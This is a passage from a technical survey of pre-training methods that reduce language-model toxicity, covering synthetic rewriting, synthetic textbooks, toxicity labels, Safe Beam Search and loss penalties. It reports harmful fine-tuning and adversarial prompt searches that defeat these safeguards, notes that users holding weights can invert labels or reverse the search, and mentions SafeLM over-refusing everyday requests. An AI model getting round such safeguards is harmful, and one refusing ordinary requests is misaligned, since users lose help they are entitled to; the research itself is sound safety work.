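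These data changes account for roughly half of SafeLM's improvement. The attack success rate (ASR) of 8.4% in the abstract of Maini and colleagues' conference paper also depends on tags that mark harmful text and on Safe Beam Search, which steers generation away from those tags. The proportions are similar for the base models, whose ASR fell from 44.1% to 28.8% with safety pre-training alone and to 11.6% when Safe Beam Search was added.

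### Knowledge, refusals and stronger attacks

The average benchmark score hardly changed, but some individual scores did. Between the raw-data model and the final one, TriviaQA fell from 35.2% to 33.3% and GSM8K from 7.0% to 4.7%, while MMLU rose from 27.4% to 28.8%. Both MMLU scores are close to chance, so that test could not have revealed much loss of knowledge. The fall on TriviaQA is small, but one would expect such a fall if rewriting drops names, dates and places.

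SafeLM showed no loss of helpfulness on PHTest, but it refused some everyday requests, which PHTest did not detect. False alarms in the scoring may have contributed to those refusals, because a harmless page wrongly given a score of 4 becomes an example of refusing something harmless. Maini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

None of these results measures toxic language. Maini and colleagues found that phrases associated with harm were much rarer in the rewritten pages than in the originals, so SafeLM may well write less toxic text too. Confirming that would require a test such as RealToxicityPrompts.

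SafeLM's resistance to misuse also has limits. *Beyond Safe Data* compared it with an ordinary model of the same size that received safety training only after pre-training. Both refused nearly all direct harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, both had an attack success rate above 75%, and SafeLM's remained above 60% even with Safe Beam Search. The two models were trained on different corpora and different amounts of text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the synthetic lessons.

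The same paper tests rewriting under more controlled conditions, in an invented world of drugs and their effects. Models with 135 million parameters learned which drugs cause which outcomes, some of them dangerous. A sentence counted as harmful only if it started from an injury and named a drug that would cause it. The paper tried several ways of dealing with these sentences, then measured how often the models could be made to answer a poisoner's question:

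| Treatment of the training text | ASR when the attacker supplies the start of the answer | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the harmful sentences | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of a dangerous outcome | Near 0% | Near 0% |

Removing only the harmful sentences was not enough because the models could work backwards from sentences about side effects. Rewriting was even less effective, presumably because a warning still links the drug to the injury. Removing every dangerous outcome worked, but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

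Rewriting therefore did worse than filtering here but better than filtering in the experiment by Maini and colleagues. The toy world's warnings followed a fixed template, while SafeWeb's text was varied, and all of the harm in the toy world comes from what the model knows. Most toxic language doesn't depend on hidden facts. Prejudice falls in between, because a lesson about why a stereotype is false has to state the stereotype, and a model could learn the stereotype without learning why it is false.

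### Training on synthetic textbooks

Microsoft's phi-1.5, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, is an early test of replacing web text altogether. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes its training corpus of about 30 billion tokens. Existing language models wrote roughly 20 billion of those tokens as new textbook-like passages about science, daily life and how people think, based on 20,000 chosen topics. Most of the rest is computer code, including six billion tokens of filtered code, the only part of the corpus that a machine did not write. The model trained on 150 billion tokens, so on average it saw each text about five times.

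Li, Bubeck and colleagues wrote 86 prompts designed to provoke toxic or biased answers, and graded the answers by hand:

| Model | Passed | Failed | Did not understand | Failures among graded passes and fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 47 | 34 | 4 | 42% |
| Llama2-7B | 19 | 54 | 13 | 74% |
| Falcon-7B | 19 | 50 | 17 | 72% |

The figures for phi-1.5 add up to 85, so one answer is missing. The pass counts for the other two models follow from the reported totals. Even so, phi-1.5 did much better than two web-trained models more than five times its size.

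The test is too small and informal to show why the three models' results differ. Li, Bubeck and colleagues chose the prompts and graded the answers themselves, and the models differ in size and in many details of training. The team had also trained phi-1.5-web-only, which has the same architecture as phi-1.5 but learned from filtered web pages and code. Comparing those two models would have been fairer, but the results for the 86 prompts do not include phi-1.5-web-only.

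*Textbooks Are All You Need II* also tests phi-1.5 on 6,541 sentences from ToxiGen. This second test measures whether a model assigns lower probability to the toxic sentences than to the benign ones, so it doesn't require classifying generated text. That avoids some errors of toxicity classifiers, but a model can rank the sentences well and still write something offensive in response to some prompts. From both tests, the paper concludes that phi-1.5 is less prone to toxic output than some other base models but is not immune.

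"Textbooks Are All You Need II" includes an example that suggests how training text affects a model's output. The prompt asks a model to continue the thoughts of an AI that has just become self-aware. Falcon-7B wrote about killing humans, a plot familiar from science fiction. Phi-1.5, which was trained largely on synthetic textbooks, wrote about trying to understand people's motives and then drifted into a lesson on theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's thoughts. A base model continues a prompt in the style of its training text, and the textbooks contain fewer stories about machines killing people. However, Llama2-7B, which was trained on ordinary text, also gave a harmless answer.

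Later models in the Phi series add little evidence on toxic generation. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) covers models with 14 billion parameters and tests whether they can recognise toxic statements about groups without treating every mention of a group as toxic. Reasoning training improved accuracy on either the toxic or the neutral statements, but not both. These models also had extensive post-training, so their results are weak evidence of the effect of synthetic text. The evidence that synthetic textbooks reduce toxicity still comes largely from phi-1.5, and a controlled comparison would make it much stronger.

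### Learning to translate from nonsense

Text generated by a language model still indirectly contains human language. He, Blackwood and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Pre-Training Tasks for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to avoid even that. Translation systems sometimes produce hallucinated toxicity, an offensive word in the translation with no counterpart in the original. Much of their training text comes from the web, so He and colleagues asked how much of it they could replace with nonsense.

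Their first method disguises real text. They took two million German–English sentence pairs and gave each word a fixed nonsense replacement. They then swapped words for their replacements with probability $R$:

| $R$ | English side of one training pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | My second comment is rather more serious |
| 0.25 | My IJODB comment is AHBNB more serious |
| 1 | UKVFB IJODB XRWOB SZEIA AHBNB LATAA MCSDA ETFJA |

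The disguised sentences keep their word order, grammar and word frequencies. A second method joins short matching phrases from a small translated corpus into long, ungrammatical sentences.

The third method uses no human text. He et al. built a vocabulary from the 17,576 possible combinations of three lowercase letters and generated random sequences from it. In the simplest task, the model copies the sequence. In another, it converts the sequence to capitals, while random insertions and deletions stop it from learning that the input and output always have the same length. The most complex task repeatedly splits the sequence into smaller parts and randomly swaps neighbouring ones. The model has to learn to move whole groups of words together, as a translator does between languages with different word orders.

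After pre-training, the models learned to translate real text from small datasets, such as 18,000 Burmese-English sentence pairs. They used a standard small transformer architecture, which originally had about 65 million parameters. He et al. found that disguising as much as 75% of the words in the pre-training data reduced translation quality only slightly. Even with every word disguised, pre-training often produced better translations than training from scratch. They also report that their synthetic methods substantially reduced hallucinated toxicity compared with pre-training on real translations.

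The methods differ in how well they keep toxic language out of pre-training. When $R$ is 0.75, a slur in the corpus appears undisguised about a quarter of the time. Joining phrases from a small corpus can repeat any insults it contains. Only the fully generated sequences and the fully disguised text keep slurs out of pre-training entirely, so that the model can learn them only from the final translation data. A set of 18,000 sentences has the advantage of being small enough for people to read.

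The benefit for a general language model is less clear. A translation model takes its content from the source sentence, but a chatbot needs facts, vocabulary and an understanding of social situations, which it cannot learn from random three-letter words. It would still need the long stage of training on real text afterwards, including the toxic text.

### A short synthetic phase before ordinary pre-training

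Recent work uses artificial sequences as a brief preparation for ordinary pre-training. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, generate them with 1,000 small recurrent neural networks, programs that process a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The networks have random parameters and no training. Each one produces tokens according to

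$$h_t = A\,e_{x_{t-1}} + W h_{t-1} + b, \qquad x_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{C h_t + d}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $e_{x_{t-1}}$ identifies the previous token, $h_t$ is the running summary, a vector of 64 numbers, and $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. The matrices $A$, $W$ and $C$ and the vectors $b$ and $d$ are random and fixed. The output looks like gibberish, but each token depends on earlier ones, so a language model can learn from it.

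Guo and colleagues trained models on these sequences for 500 steps and then on text from C4, in which they had replaced some samples with random tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the first phase used only 65 million tokens. With 15% of the samples corrupted, that model then needed 49% less text to reach the same loss as a model trained without the first phase. Across the noise levels tested at this size, the first phase reduced the final loss by 0.10 to 0.15, which lowers perplexity by 10% to 14%.

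The structure of the sequences seems to matter. In models with 160 million parameters, purely random tokens gave almost no benefit, and sequences of matching brackets helped less than the main synthetic sequences. At 1 billion parameters, a control given extra C4 text instead of the synthetic sequences improved only slightly. The prepared models also gradually paid less attention to corrupted tokens when predicting other corrupted tokens, which may explain why the noise harmed them less.

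This work does not test toxicity, and there is little reason to expect it to reduce toxicity directly. Unlike random tokens, which have no pattern worth learning, insults are fluent and often predictable from context, so a model that learns more efficiently could learn them more efficiently too. The method might help indirectly, because a developer who needs less text can discard more of it. However, the relative gains were largest on noisy data, so a developer who has already selected the cleanest pages should expect to save less than 49%.

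### What synthetic text leaves out and passes on

The instructions for SafeWeb specify language suited to children and sentences that are harmless on their own, so they remove much slang and other informal speech along with the insults. A model that learned mostly from such text would have little experience of how people argue, joke or reclaim a slur. It could miss an insult in current slang or mistake friendly banter for abuse. Longpre and colleagues found that filtered models got worse at recognising difficult hate speech, which makes this a serious possibility.

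Direct testimony can also disappear. The instructions for the moral-education articles require the third person and a focus on the ethical principle, so someone's account of being attacked could become general advice about respect, without the details of what happened or who saw it. For such pages, a developer could keep the original wording and add a short explanation next to it.

Whether a synthetic corpus includes rare facts depends on how the developer chooses topics. Phi-1.5's 20 billion tokens of new text cover 20,000 topics, an average of a million tokens each. This covers each topic thoroughly, but a fact outside the list gets in only by chance. Li, Bubeck and colleagues put samples of web pages into their prompts to increase variety. They also trained a similar model on a mixture of synthetic text, code and filtered web pages. It scored 41.4% on HumanEval, a programming test, compared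 with 34.1% for phi-1.5, but only 37.9% on MMLU, compared with 37.6%. Neither test would detect the loss of slang, local history or personal experience, so stable benchmark scores are weak evidence that a synthetic corpus has kept them.

A synthetic corpus also passes on the habits of the model that wrote it. Phi-1.5's answer about the self-aware AI repeats its closing lesson almost word for word, as a bad textbook might. Phi-1.5's 34 failures show that leaving web pages out of the training data does not remove toxicity, though the prompts were leading and the source of the failures is unknown. Some prejudice could have come through the models that wrote the textbooks, since they were trained on human text.

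One model generated all of SafeWeb, so its small errors add up. If 1% of the text contained an invented detail like the trees in the Duluth conversation, that would affect a billion tokens. Changing the format from podcast to textbook varies the style but probably does little to change the model's assumptions. Using several models would help more, provided they don't share the same biases.

### What generating the text costs

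The cost of preparing a synthetic corpus is easy to underestimate. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token that it reads or writes, and about six for each token that it trains on. This gives a rough estimate for SafeLM, assuming that the larger scorer read every token in the 600 billion that Maini and colleagues filtered and that training used the same number:

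| Step | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the pages with Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 600 billion | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 137% |
| Write SafeWeb with LLaMA 3.1-8B | 8 billion | 100 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 26% |
| Pre-train SafeLM | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 100% |

On these assumptions, scoring the pages took more computation than training the model, and about five times as much as writing the lessons. The estimate leaves out the computation for reading the originals and for writing the refusals and articles. *Beyond Safe Data* labels its corpus with a classifier of 0.6 billion parameters. A scorer of that size would reduce the computation for scoring to about 12% of that for pre-training. The share would also be smaller for a larger model. Even with the original scorer, scoring and rewriting would add only about 4% to the computation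 for training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same corpus.

Training Phi-1.5 took 1,500 GPU hours, against more than 80,000 for Llama-7B, but the 1,500 hours do not include generating the 20 billion tokens of synthetic text. Li, Bubeck and colleagues say that computing power was less of a difficulty than the need to choose topics carefully, look for gaps in the model's knowledge and revise the data repeatedly.

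Other developers can avoid some of this expense because Maini and colleagues have published SafeWeb, RefuseWeb and the moral-education articles. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* uses the same interventions to test how early in training they should begin.

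## Labelling text by toxicity during pre-training

Labelling marks toxic passages but leaves them in the corpus, whereas filtering, rewriting and synthetic replacement all keep them away from the model. The model learns what kind of text goes with each label, and users later supply the non-toxic label when they generate text. Researchers call this *conditional training* because the model learns how probable a text is given its label.

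### What a label teaches

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split each document into sentences and put a control token in front of every sentence. A control token is an extra item in the vocabulary that stands for a property of the text, in this case "good" or "bad". If $x^i$ is the sentence in position $i$ and $c^i$ is its control token, the loss for a document of $m$ sentences is

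$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x;\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\log \Pr(c^i \mid c^1,x^1,\dots,c^{i-1},x^{i-1};\theta) + \log \Pr(x^i \mid c^1,x^1,\dots,x^{i-1},c^i;\theta)\Big]$$

This is the ordinary next-token loss on text that contains labels. The first term trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be toxic, and the second trains it to predict that sentence given the label.

With labelling, the model still trains on toxic documents at full weight, whereas a filter would remove them. It learns their vocabulary and facts, along with the features for which they were given the bad token, and stores all of this in the same parameters it uses for everything else.

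Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use a short formula to explain why the label changes the output. Without a label, a model has to infer from the text so far what kind of text it is reading. Its prediction for the next token $x_t$ is therefore an average over the possible kinds $f$:

$$\Pr(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_f \Pr(x_t \mid x_{<t}, f)\,\Pr(f \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose that "idiot" has a 40% chance of coming next in toxic text and a 1% chance in non-toxic text. If the passage so far suggests a 20% chance that the text is toxic, the model gives "idiot" a probability of $0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.01$, or about 9%. If earlier insults raise the chance that the text is toxic to 90%, the probability of "idiot" rises to about 36%. A model that is given the non-toxic label and relies on it fully keeps the probability at 1% in both cases. In practice, models rely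 on the label only partly.

### From a weak test to a strong one

The first results on toxicity were poor. In RealToxicityPrompts (2020), Gehman and colleagues further trained the already pre-trained GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) on about 150,000 documents, some of which began with a token for "toxic" or "non-toxic". They put the non-toxic token in front of every test prompt, but TP on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.44. Further training on unlabelled non-toxic documents instead lowered it to 0.23. The labels may have come too late, since GPT-2 had already learned from 40 gigabytes of unlabelled web text.

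A label that the model has never learned can backfire. According to *RSA-Control* (2024), telling GPT-2 in the prompt that the text is non-toxic made its output more toxic. This is probably because people on the web tend to write such statements just before something readers might find offensive.

Korbak and colleagues used labels from the start of pre-training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, scored every sentence with Detoxify and marked it with a good or bad token depending on whether its score passed a threshold. They left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the models' general ability. To test a model, they prompted it with only the good token, had it write 4,096 texts and averaged the Detoxify scores. The average was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, a reduction of 92%. The conditional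 model's average was still falling at the end of training.

These are average scores for unprompted text, so they are far lower than EMT or TP and not comparable with either. Detoxify also both labelled the training text and scored the output, which makes the result look better than it is.

The threshold was unusually strict, at 0.00056 in the paper's settings. If that is a toxicity score, as the method implies, a sentence had to score about 900 times lower than the usual cut-off of 0.5 to count as good. The bad token would then have been applied to a lot of harmless text, and the good token would have meant something closer to "bland" than to "non-toxic". This might partly explain why the method worked so well and why its output was somewhat less diverse than the ordinary model's.

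### Conditional training against other objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using the same scores. To measure how much each method reduced the model's ability, they estimated the new model's KL divergence from GPT-3 on 4,096 texts that GPT-3 had generated. GPT-3 is much more capable, so a lower divergence suggests greater ability. But the measure also favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, which had no training against toxicity.

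| Objective | Treatment of toxic text | Toxicity of unprompted output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Predict it after the bad token | Lowest | Lowest KL divergence of the five; LAMBADA accuracy slightly above the ordinary model's |
| Filtering | Drop the worst documents and repeat the rest | Second lowest | Lower LAMBADA accuracy |
| Unlikelihood | Make its tokens less probable | Much lower than the ordinary model's | Very low LAMBADA accuracy |
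| Two forms of reward weighting | Give it less weight in the loss | Slightly lower than the ordinary model's | Clear loss of ability |

Of the five methods, only conditional training was on the Pareto frontier for toxicity. The model trained this way also scored closest to the ordinary model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

Filtering was a strong competitor to conditional training, but unlikelihood training resisted adversarial prompts better than either. Korbak and colleagues used another language model, InstructGPT, to search for prompts that would draw out toxic text, giving it the most successful prompts from earlier rounds as examples. After ten rounds, the most effective prompt for each model produced continuations with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditional model and 0.008 from the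 unlikelihood model. The conditional model's scores were still rising after the tenth round, so further rounds would probably have drawn out more toxic text.

This weakness may be partly due to how the researchers supplied the label. They gave the good token once, before the prompt, and blocked both tokens after that. In training, nearly every sentence had its own token, but in the test the effect of a single token had to last through an abusive prompt that contradicted it.

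### Labels in plain English

Prabhumoye and colleagues labelled 2,000-token samples instead of single sentences, and wrote the labels in ordinary words rather than special tokens. They tested two kinds of label. MEDA puts a score before the sample, either "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5". INST uses an instruction or description, such as "This is a non-toxic post", chosen at random from a few phrasings.

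Both methods label only the samples at the two ends of the scale, and leave some of those unlabelled so that the model also learns to work without labels. In a corpus of one million samples with the same distribution of scores as theirs, INST would treat the samples as follows:

| Perspective API score | Samples | Labelled | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 41,400 | 37,260 as toxic | 4,140 |
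| 0.1 to 0.5 | 612,700 | None | 612,700 |
| Below 0.1 | 345,900 | 311,310 as non-toxic | 34,590 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 348,570 | 651,430 |

MEDA labels the same number of toxic samples but only half of the cleanest ones. Every labelled sample gets one of the two fixed scores, even if its real score was 0.01 or 0.8. When Prabhumoye and colleagues used the real scores to two decimal places instead, TP fell by only 7%, perhaps because each score then appeared too rarely for the model to learn it well.

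They tested the models on all the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, toxic and non-toxic together, with and without the non-toxic label in front. The table gives TP for models trained on 150 million samples. The filter removed samples that scored above 0.5 and put cleaner ones in their place.

| Model size | Ordinary | Filter | MEDA, no label | MEDA, label | INST, no label | INST, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
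| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Across the four versions with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, INST lowered TP by an average of 61% when the prompt carried the label. Without the label, it lowered TP by about 8%, less than half the filter's reduction. Nearly nine tenths of INST's reduction therefore depended on including the label in the prompt.

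The comparison with filtering also slightly favours INST, because this filter removed only 4% of the corpus. In the smallest model, trained on 96 million samples, a stricter filter with a threshold of 0.35 lowered TP from 0.36 to 0.23. INST with the label still did better, at 0.15.

With INST, average accuracy on five general benchmarks stayed within about 1% of the ordinary model's. Prabhumoye and colleagues contrast this with published results for the steering method DExperts. At 1.3 billion parameters, DExperts lowered TP by 69.5%, compared with 63.5% for INST, but reduced benchmark accuracy by 15%.

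### Do labelled models recognise toxicity better?

If labels preserve the knowledge that a filter discards, models trained on labelled text should be better at recognising offensive text. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested this by showing each model 32 examples and asking it to judge further texts, for instance whether they were intentionally insulting. INST improved the average result by 1.3% over the ordinary model, while filtering improved it by 2.5%.

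We can learn very little from these figures, because the smaller models could hardly do the task. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks an offensive text above an inoffensive one, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary models scored between 50.0% and 53.8%. A 1.3% gain on such a score is less than one percentage point.

The 8.3-billion-parameter model is a slightly better test. Its AUC was 54.7% with ordinary training, 61.0% with filtering and 61.7% with INST. Both methods helped, but the difference between them is too small to be evidence that labelling preserves more knowledge. The theoretical argument for labels is sound, but demonstrating it convincingly would require larger or fine-tuned models. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering did weaken the recognition of difficult hate speech in such models.

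### A tag that the model learns to predict

The labels described so far come before the text they describe. Maini and colleagues instead inserted a special tag at random positions within text that their scorers had rated as unsafe. The tags amounted to 5% of the text's length, or about 100 tags in a passage of 2,000 tokens. Safe text never contained the tag. They also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

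The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag at each position reflects how likely the text is to be unsafe. If the tag takes up 5% of positions in unsafe text and none in safe text, a well-trained model should give it a probability of about 4% in a passage that appears 80% likely to be unsafe.

Safe Beam Search uses this estimate while the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each of them with its most likely next tokens, and retains the most probable results. The safe version adds a check:

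1. Extend each partial text with its most likely next tokens to form a set of candidates.
2. Run the model one step ahead on every candidate and read off the probability of the tag.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the candidates with the highest overall probability and repeat.

Suppose the search keeps two partial texts and has four candidates for continuing "Those people should be". The figures are invented:

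| Candidate | Log-probability | Tag probability | Ordinary search | Safe search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "driven out" | −1.0 | 0.040 | Keep | Discard |
| "punished" | −1.4 | 0.030 | Keep | Discard |
| "heard" | −1.9 | 0.002 | Discard | Keep |
| "consulted" | −2.5 | 0.001 | Discard | Keep |

Because the rule compares candidates with each other, the tag probabilities don't need to be accurate as long as they rank the candidates correctly. This is useful because the probabilities are probably too low. An unsafe passage of 60 tokens would contain no tag only about 5% of the time, so a model could treat the absence of tags in its own output as evidence that the text is safe. The drawback is that the search always discards half the candidates, so it continues with harmful text if every candidate is harmful and discards good text unnecessarily if all are harmless. The look-ahead also takes extra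 computation, because the model has to process every candidate, including those it discards.

### How much the tag adds to the synthetic data

Maini and colleagues combined the tag with their rewritten pages, refusals and moral-education articles, so the overall result doesn't isolate the tag's effect. The results for their 1.7-billion-parameter base models give a rough breakdown. Safety pre-training lowered the ASR from 44.1% to 28.8%, and Safe Beam Search lowered it further to 11.6%. The search eliminated 60% of the remaining harmful completions, a larger share than the 35% that safety pre-training had eliminated.

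Two comparisons are missing. One is a model trained on raw data plus tags, which would show whether the search works without the synthetic text. The other is the safety-trained model with ordinary beam search, because switching from random sampling to any kind of beam search changes a model's output. A separate classifier could also rank the candidates without requiring tags in pre-training.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* repeated the experiment at the same model size. A simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe text more cleanly using the model's internal activations when training had included the tags, which supports the idea that tags help a model tell the two apart. Safe Beam Search also worked best when tagging began with the first training token. But some outputs went straight to the tag and ended there. The paper suggests that a developer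 replace these with a standard refusal, which makes more sense for a chatbot than for a tool that completes a user's own text.

Models may also forget what the tag means during later training, so Maini and colleagues included some tagged harmful examples when they trained their models to follow instructions.

### Web addresses as labels

Scoring a whole corpus takes computation, but most web pages already have an address that can serve as a label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes MeCo, a method that puts the site's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each document. Unlike Korbak and colleagues, Gao, Wettig and colleagues left the label out of the loss, so the model learned to use the domain name but not to predict it. They removed the domain names for the last 10% of training.

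MeCo was mainly meant to make pre-training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens, matched the benchmark average of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Random strings worked as well as the addresses, so the benefit seems to come mostly from marking which documents belong together.

The addresses can also steer the model's output. Gao and colleagues repeated Korbak and colleagues' unprompted toxicity test, using Wikipedia's address as the prefix instead of the good token. They report that with this prefix their model was several times less likely to produce toxic output than an ordinary model without a prefix. The prefix also reduced the ordinary model's toxicity, but by less.

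An older result suggests that the effect would be much weaker with a prompt. CTRL, a 2019 model with 1.63 billion parameters, was trained on text labelled with its source. Gehman and colleagues found that its unprompted output was much less toxic with the Wikipedia label than with the label for general web pages. On non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, TP was 0.44 with the Wikipedia label and 0.50 with the web label. On toxic prompts, the rates were 0.82 and 0.85. A source label mainly sets the subject and style of a text, so it has less effect when a prompt has already set them.

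Google also used toxicity control tokens in PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023. Korbak and colleagues cite it as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pre-training data. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested the effect of reducing the share of samples with a non-toxic label from 31% to 3.8%. TP with the label rose from 0.14 to 0.25 at 357 million parameters, but only from 0.14 to 0.18 at 1.3 billion, so larger models may need fewer labels.

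### When the classifier is wrong

Labels are only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them. Suppose that 4% of a corpus is toxic, and that the classifier catches 80% of the toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. More than a third of the texts labelled toxic would then be harmless, and 0.84% of those labelled non-toxic would be toxic. A model that learned the labels perfectly would still write toxic text at that rate when given the non-toxic label, which gives a TP of 0.19 over 25 independent continuations.

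Such errors affect labelling differently from filtering. A filter lets politely worded prejudice through unmarked, but a labeller may mark it as non-toxic. Harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags stays in the corpus, which is an advantage over filtering, but the model learns to avoid writing like that when given the non-toxic label. This matters most for dialects and groups that classifiers misjudge. INST leaves the middle of the scale unlabelled, which should reduce both problems.

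The length of the labelled text matters too. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored ten documents whole and in pieces. One document of about 9,900 characters scored 0.09 whole, low enough for a non-toxic label. Its pieces averaged 0.21 or 0.24, depending on their size, which would have left the document unlabelled. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

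### When the label is missing or reversed

A developer who runs a model as a service can add the label to every request without the user noticing. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can leave the label out, just as they can leave out steering. Without their label, the INST models were more toxic than the filtered ones, so a developer who releases weights should filter as well.

A model trained only on labelled text may also perform worse when the labels are missing. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses in until the end of training and then tested the model without them, its benchmark average was 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. On one test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 37.2%. With the final unlabelled stage, the average rose to 56.7%. That stage adds little compute, and developers who label most of a corpus should probably include a similar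 one.

Users can also ask for the opposite label. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic instruction would make a model write toxic text, and a user could type it into the prompt because it is plain English. The good and bad tokens of Korbak and colleagues are safer because a service can refuse to accept special tokens from its users, but this only works while the developer controls access. Someone who has the weights can reverse Safe Beam Search just as easily by keeping the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.

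### Keeping the label out of the prompt's reach

In all these methods, the label and the user's text enter the model in the same token sequence, so a strong enough prompt can outweigh the label. Castillo and colleagues separate the two. Their main model, which has 3 billion parameters, uses an encoder that receives only labels and a decoder that writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every step, but the text cannot change that output.

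The researchers also replaced the two labels with 844 taken from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that breaks down another model's internal activations into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one recognisable kind of content. For each segment of about 256 tokens, the encoder received labels marking some features as present and others as absent, with the rest left unspecified. To make the model depend on the labels, the researchers spliced together segments from different documents, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next.

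The model was trained on less than 5% as many tokens as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is of similar size, but it could be steered about as well and was much better at resisting prompts optimised to counteract the steering. A cleaner comparison is between a version with 400 million parameters and a model with the same parameter count and training recipe but no separate channel. The version with the channel was easier to steer and harder to subvert. These tests measured steering in general, so the effect on toxicity scores may be larger or smaller.

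Even with a separate channel, someone still has to set the label. Otherwise, the model predicts the features of the next segment from the text so far and follows that prediction, so an abusive context can again lead to an abusive continuation.

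## Penalising toxic tokens in the training objective

A model trained on text with toxicity labels still learns to write toxic text, and it avoids doing so only when given the right label. Developers can avoid teaching it to write toxic text by changing the loss on toxic tokens. The text stays in the corpus, and a classifier or another selector flags the tokens whose loss should change.

### Four treatments of a toxic token

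When the next token in a training text is an insult to which the model gives probability $p$, ordinary training adds $-\log p$ to the loss, which trains the model to make the insult more probable. *Loss masking* leaves the token out of the loss. *Unlikelihood training* adds $-\log(1-p)$, which shrinks as the insult becomes less probable. *Subtracted log-likelihood*, the harshest option, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss and adds $\log p$, which trains the model to make the insult as improbable as possible.

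Training changes $p$ by moving the token's logit $z$, the raw score behind the probability. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the force of each penalty on the logit is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{dz}\log p = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p$$

Training moves against these gradients, so both penalties lower the logit.

| Treatment | Loss | Push on the logit | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
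|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn as usual | $-\log p$ | Up by $1-p$ | +0.99 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Skip | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood | $-\log(1-p)$ | Down by $p$ | −0.01 | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Subtracted log-likelihood | $\log p$ | Down by $1-p$ | −0.99 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

These figures, and the consequences that follow from them, are a derivation from the formulas and not a measured result.

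Most insults are improbable in most contexts, and unlikelihood has almost no effect on improbable tokens. At $p = 0.01$, the subtracted log-likelihood pushes about 99 times as hard. Unlikelihood weakens further as it lowers $p$, while the subtracted log-likelihood approaches its full force as $p$ approaches zero. Its loss also keeps falling without limit, so training keeps pushing the token's probability down.

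That force can damage fluency, because lowering the probability of the insult also changes the probabilities of harmless words. Suppose the candidates after "Those people are" are "right" at 60%, "wrong" at 39% and "idiots" at 1%. One step of size 1 with the subtracted log-likelihood lowers the logit of "idiots" by 0.99 and raises the other two in proportion to their own probabilities, by 0.60 and 0.39. The new probabilities are 65.3%, 34.4% and 0.2%. "Wrong" is harmless, but it loses almost five percentage points to "right", which was already the most likely word. The same step with unlikelihood changes each probability by less than a tenth of a point.

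Penalising an unlikely token lowers its probability and moves most of the freed probability to the token that was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it grows stronger as the penalised token becomes less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. A model trained with many of these penalties should become overconfident and repetitive.

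Unlikelihood has the opposite weakness. If the selector wrongly flags a very predictable word, such as the "of" in "because of", unlikelihood pushes it down by 0.9 or more. The subtracted log-likelihood starts gently and pushes harder as the word becomes less probable.

### Why a penalty can do more than a mask

Imagine 100 training texts that all reach the same point. In ten of them the next word is the same insult, and the selector flags four of those ten. A model that fits these texts perfectly gives the insult the following probability:

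| Treatment of the four flagged copies | Probability of the insult |
|---|---|
| Learn as usual | 10/100 = 10% |
| Skip | 6/96 = 6.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 6/100 = 6% |
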